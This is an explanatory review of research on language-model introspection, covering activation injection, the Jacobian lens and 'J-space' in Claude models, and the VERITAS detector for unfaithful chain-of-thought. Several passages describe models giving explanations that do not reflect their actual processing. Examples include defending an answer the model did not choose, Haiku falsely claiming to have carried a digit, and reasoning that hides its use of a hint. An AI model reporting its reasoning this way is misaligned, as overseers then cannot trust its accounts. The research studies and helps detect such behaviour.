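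Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. Llama-3-8B, a different model with similar activations, described Llama-3.1-8B's patterns as well as Llama-3.1-8B did itself. When the researchers first trained a conversion that brought Llama-3.1-8B's activations close to those of the 70B model, the 70B model's score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8, closing more than half of the gap to 49.7. The remaining gap could come from an imperfect conversion or from something that only the original model can use.

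Input ablation needs a different explanation, because the explainer is given only the question and the hint. An explainer can better predict what the model would answer without the hint if it tends to answer that kind of question the same way. A copy of Qwen can work through the question and will usually reach Qwen's answer, while Llama will sometimes reach a different one.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that such a simulation would count as privileged access but deny that it would be introspection in the strong sense. Strong introspection requires a model to represent something about its own states, such as "my answer was a guess". Using hidden states is not enough, because every computation in a language model uses them, including judging whether a review is positive.

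Singh and colleagues also question Lindsey's result. In his experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations alone but began with a prompt such as "You are obsessed with X." Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they also often reported altered activations on the new trials. Given a choice between a manipulated prompt, altered activations and no intervention, neither model could reliably tell the two manipulations apart.

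This weakens Lindsey's result as evidence that models monitor their activations. It does not show that the Claude models he tested would fail too, since Singh and colleagues had no access to the version he used. Naming the injected concept also takes more than noticing something odd. However, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect an injection without identifying its content. If so, Lindsey's result would again show only a general sense that something is wrong.

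Comparing two closely related models could show whether a model's advantage in explaining itself comes from shared representations or from access to its own processing. Researchers could train two copies of a model to decide on loans, so that one relies more on income and the other more on debt, while keeping their activations similar enough for each to read the other's. Both copies would then learn to explain both models from the same texts and activations. Shared representations would be enough to account for the advantage if each copy explained the other as well as itself. If each explained itself better, it must be using something particular to itself.

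That could still be simulation, since each copy can repeat the decision and check which factor matters. To test this, the researchers would need to alter one run, for example by temporarily making the income model rely on debt without changing the text. A model that explained the run by repeating the decision would still cite income, its usual factor. A model that detected only that something was unusual would give the same report whichever factor the researchers had altered. If the model correctly cited debt, and did so better than a sibling given the same activations, neither a shared format nor simulation would easily explain the result.

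Singh and colleagues would also want evidence of how the model produced its report, because a simple detector for the altered state could give the right answer without representing that state as the model's own. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking for computation that the decision and the self-report share. In the loan example, researchers could disable the components through which debt affected the decision and see whether both the decision and the explanation changed.

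## Reportable and automatic processing inside a language model

Ron Sun designed CLARION with two levels. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) claim that a comparable division arose in Anthropic's Claude models without anyone designing it. They think a small part of a model's activations holds information the model can put into words and reason with, while the rest does automatic work such as keeping sentences grammatical. Dual-process theory divides human thought in a similar way. If they are right, a model's behaviour may come from one kind of processing and its explanation of that behaviour from the other.

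### The Jacobian lens

To find the reportable part, Gurnee and colleagues look for activations that tend to make a model say a particular word, immediately or later in the text. Slightly raising one number in a middle layer causes changes in the later layers, which shift the numbers in the final layer. The Jacobian is a table of these shifts, with one entry for each pair of a middle-layer number and a final-layer number.

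The table is different for every text, because the later layers respond to context. A pattern for France might promote "Paris" in a sentence about capitals and "wine" in one about dinner. Gurnee and colleagues want the word that a pattern promotes in general, so they average the tables over 1,000 short texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ for token t, h_final,t′ is the final layer's activation for the same token or a later one, and E is the average. To read an activation, a program multiplies it by this average table and then applies the model's usual last step:

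lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The function norm rescales the numbers, W_U turns them into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a list of words ranked by probability. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

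An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and treats every layer as if it were the last. It works well in late layers but mostly gives noise in earlier ones. Another method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, which makes it worse at showing intermediate steps. On a question about the colour of Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the network.

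### The J-space

The lens gives each token a direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation. There are more tokens than numbers in the activation, so a mixture of enough directions could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions in each mixture, usually no more than 25, and no negative amounts. The J-space is the set of activations that these mixtures can produce.

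Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the directions are (1, 0) for "spider", (0, 1) for "leg" and (0.6, 0.8) for "web". If a mixture can use only one direction, the closest it can get to the activation (3, 1) is three times "spider", or (3, 0), which is the J-space part of the activation. The remainder is (0, 1), and the J-space part accounts for 9/10 of the activation's squared length.

In Claude, the J-space part accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, notes that this is not the same as a tenth of the information. The same units carry both the J-space part and the rest, so the J-space is not a separate compartment.

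This structure emerged during Claude's training, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Claude's developers did not build it in. Gurnee and colleagues also found it in a model that had learned only to predict text and had not yet been trained as an assistant.

### Swapping what a model reports

If a model reports what is in its J-space, changing the contents should change the report. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". They measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions each activation contained, and exchanged the two amounts:

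h → h + (c_R − c_S)(v_S − v_R)

Here v_S and v_R are the directions for the two sports, and c_S and c_R are the amounts of each in an activation. If the activation contains 5 of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby", the swap removes 4 of "Soccer" and adds 4 of "Rugby". After the swap, the model said it had thought of rugby.

To check whether a pattern outside the J-space could have worked equally well, the researchers obtained a representation of each concept without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a J-space part, which held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder.

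They ran a similar test on 90 questions that need an unstated intermediate fact, like the one about the spider. If swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, the model must be using the concept to work out the answer.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step question: new answer came first |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
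| The J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else | 5% | 28% |
| Everything else, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming results are partly expected, because the lens finds directions that promote a word, so adding the "Rugby" direction should make the model more likely to say "Rugby". The researchers also scaled both parts to the same size, although the J-space part of a concept is normally only about a quarter as long as the rest. The comparison between 59% and 5% therefore shows how strongly each part affects the report at equal size, not how much it normally contributes.

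The two-step questions are better evidence because the lens was not built to find directions that change "8" to "6". The 28% suggests that information outside the J-space also matters, but most of that information's effect disappeared when the researchers kept the J-space from changing in response.

### Naming one language and writing another

Gurnee and colleagues then looked for tasks in which the model uses the same information without relying on the J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages that never named the language they were written in, and swapped that language for another in the J-space. These are the results for a Spanish passage.

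| Task | Normal answer | Answer after swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through (a French sentence had been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

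All of these tasks depend on the passage being in Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap almost always changed the answer when the model had to name the language or reason from it, but had little effect on the other two tasks. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks. Swapping the word had little effect when the model was continuing the passage, even though someone who saw "Spanish" in the J-space could reasonably have concluded that this was why the model wrote in Spanish.

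However, the researchers applied this swap only to the question's tokens. The passage was still in Spanish and its activations were unaltered, so the model could have taken the language from there. The experiment shows that continuing the passage doesn't depend on the label in the question's activations, but it doesn't rule out a role for the J-space while the model was reading the passage.

### Counting characters without reporting the count

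The second experiment applied the swap at every token. To continue a text with lines of roughly equal length, a model must start each new line at about the right point. Earlier work had shown that models count the characters in each line to do this. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 such passages with three tasks, and exchanged every count in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties.

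| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | Breaks it at the same place |
| Say how many characters are in a line | At 20 tokens | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 tokens | F | S |

The table shows one passage, and the other ten gave similar results. The model used a count to break its lines, but this count was not in the J-space in any form the lens could read. The number appeared there when a question called for it, and even more often when the model had to use it in a further step, although the answer was then only a letter.

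The J-space contained no numbers during the first task, so the swap had almost nothing to exchange and, unsurprisingly, the line breaks stayed where they were. The main evidence is the count's absence from the J-space. The lens detected the count in the other two tasks, which makes it less likely that it just missed the count in the first. The model therefore seems to hold the count in one form for breaking lines and in another for reporting it.

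### Correct reports that do not come from the process

"There are 46 characters in this line" is a correct report of a number that affects where the model breaks its lines. But the swap shows that the report and the line breaks come from different representations. After the swap, the model reports a number in the sixties but still breaks its lines in the forties. A report can therefore be correct without being read from the process that drove the behaviour.

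This differs from inferring a reason from general beliefs, as the shoppers probably did when they explained their choice of stockings. The model presumably derives both representations from the same text, so a longer line would change the report as well as the line break. The report is reliable as long as the two representations agree, but it can go wrong if something affects only one of them.

This complicates the earlier test of whether an explanation draws on the process, in which a researcher alters an internal state and sees whether the explanation changes. If she alters the count before the model makes the two representations, both the line break and the report should change. If she alters only the representation used for line breaks, the report should stay the same and become false. So even if the report changes in the first case, it may not reflect a fault that affects only the representation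 used for line breaks.

Gurnee and colleagues asked for the count, not the reason for a line break, so applying their result to explanations is an inference. For longer calculations, they found that intermediate results do enter the J-space. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. These resemble the partial products people can report when they multiply in their heads. But "21" doesn't show how the model added 4 and 17, and Haiku's false claim that it had carried the 1 was about how it added.

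### Defending an answer the model did not choose

A model's explanation may also omit something in its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no obvious right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. When it had a clear preference, they wrote the start of its reply, choosing the option it had rejected, and let it continue.

When the researchers wrote in the option the model had rejected, the model argued for it in 88% of cases. This is similar to choice blindness, in which people defend a photograph they had turned down. However, right after the words stating the choice, the lens showed "BUT" much more strongly than when the researchers had written in the model's preferred option. The model's activations reflected some kind of conflict that the model didn't mention in its argument.

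When the researchers instead wrote in a factual error or an obviously wrong preference for somebody else, the model corrected it or stopped in nearly every case, so it can object to words that someone has put in its reply. The conflict may still have been accessible when the model failed to object to the unwanted preference, though the word "BUT" doesn't show that the model could have explained it.

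### What counts as automatic

Gurnee and colleagues tested what a model can do with less of its J-space by removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token, across several layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and Sonnet 4.5 became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before.

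The removal hurt performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that the written steps partly substitute for the J-space, which would make them part of the process that produces the answer.

Some of these results don't fit the ordinary idea of what is automatic. Translation depends on the J-space, but answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects does not. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" could mean "independent of the J-space". That would make the term precise, but then "automatic processing doesn't use the J-space" would be true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

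They list several other limits:

- Each direction stands for a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two unrelated words, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all.
- The readout is a list. It can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related.
- The lens gives little but noise in the first third of the layers. The reportable content may not exist yet, or the lens may be unable to read it.
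- Nobody knows what causes information to enter the J-space.

Swaps also fail fairly often. In a test of 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, exchanging one item for another gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. The two central experiments used few passages. Even if all eight language passages had given the same result, the 95% confidence interval for how often similar passages would give it would start at 63%. For the eleven line-wrapping passages, it would start at 72%.

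### Outside tests and comparison with the brain

Anthropic's researchers did this work on the company's own models, but released code for applying the lens to open ones. *J-Space* does so with Google's Gemma 3 4B, using a version of the spider question. "Spiders" is the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34, before words for body parts. The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. This reproduces the readout on a small scale, but not the swaps, which provide most of the evidence for the argument. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on an open model, in a commentary included in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

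In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare the J-space with their theory of the brain. In their theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, and information becomes available for report and flexible use when it enters a shared workspace that all the processes can access. They see strong parallels with the J-space, but also several differences.

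In people, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown this for the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues have since tested it by feeding the model blends of two countries' names. As the proportions of the blend changed, the activation varied smoothly in early layers, but from about 38% of the way through the network it switched sharply from one country to the other.

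The J-space holds about 25 words, compared with the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory, but many of those words concern the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer. The model still differs from the brain in that it passes each token through its layers once, whereas brain activity can sustain itself through loops.

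Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test based on experiments in which people have to suppress an automatic response. In a version for a language model, a passage mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and the model had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. When the researchers removed "France" from the early J-space layers, the model could still name France when asked to, but it named France by mistake about five times as often as before when asked for a different country. Suppressing a familiar response apparently depends on the J-space more than giving it does.

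Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the J-space has the same kind of blind spots as human introspection, citing choice blindness and Haiku's account of its addition, though they admit that there isn't enough evidence yet. They are well placed to judge the comparison, but their support isn't an independent check, because the work's central idea is their own theory and they exchanged ideas with Anthropic's team during the work.

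### Looking for unfaithful reasoning in the J-space

In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used the lens to judge whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. Their method, VERITAS, works as follows:

1. A program feeds a question and an existing piece of reasoning into an open model, either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B, and divides the reasoning into five stretches of equal length.
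2. For questions that have both a faithful and an unfaithful piece of reasoning, it calculates the average difference between their activations, separately for each layer and stretch.
3. It finds the words whose lens directions best match the difference. On one dataset, the words most characteristic of faithful reasoning included "text", "provided" and "assess".
4. It measures how strongly a new piece of reasoning activates those directions, and how this changes from layer to layer and from beginning to end. This record is the reasoning's trajectory through the J-space.
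5. A simple classifier uses the trajectory to label the reasoning faithful or unfaithful.

The table shows the results with Qwen3-4B. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on faithful reasoning and the accuracy on unfaithful reasoning, so a method that always gives the same label scores 50%. This matters most for BonaFide, where 87.5% of the examples are unfaithful.

| Dataset | Language model judging the text | Classifier using activations at the last token | VERITAS |
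|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (misleading hints) | 58.1% | 81.9% | 85.2% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 67.3% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| LogiQA (deduction) | 60.6% | 56.1% | 71.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 57.1% | 55.9% | 76.8% |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 64.1% |

VERITAS did best on all five datasets, though not always by much. On LogiQA, a method that tracks how the preferred answer changes during the reasoning reached 70.9%. The language models that judged the text had only 7 or 8 billion weights, so a stronger judge might have narrowed the gap.

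A more serious problem is that most of the reasoning came from other models. Ten models wrote the BonaFide examples, and four wrote the rest. VERITAS records what happens inside Llama or Qwen as it reads the text, which may be quite different from what happened inside the model that wrote it. If two models wrote the same words, one because it had followed the steps described and the other to hide its use of a hint, VERITAS would give both the same verdict.

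Its success must therefore depend on differences in the text that show up in the reader's activations. This is unsurprising for BonaFide, where an example counts as faithful if the text acknowledges the hint. To support their claim that the method shows how and where reasoning becomes unfaithful, Wang and colleagues would need to apply the lens to each model while it was writing and check the verdicts against interventions on that model.
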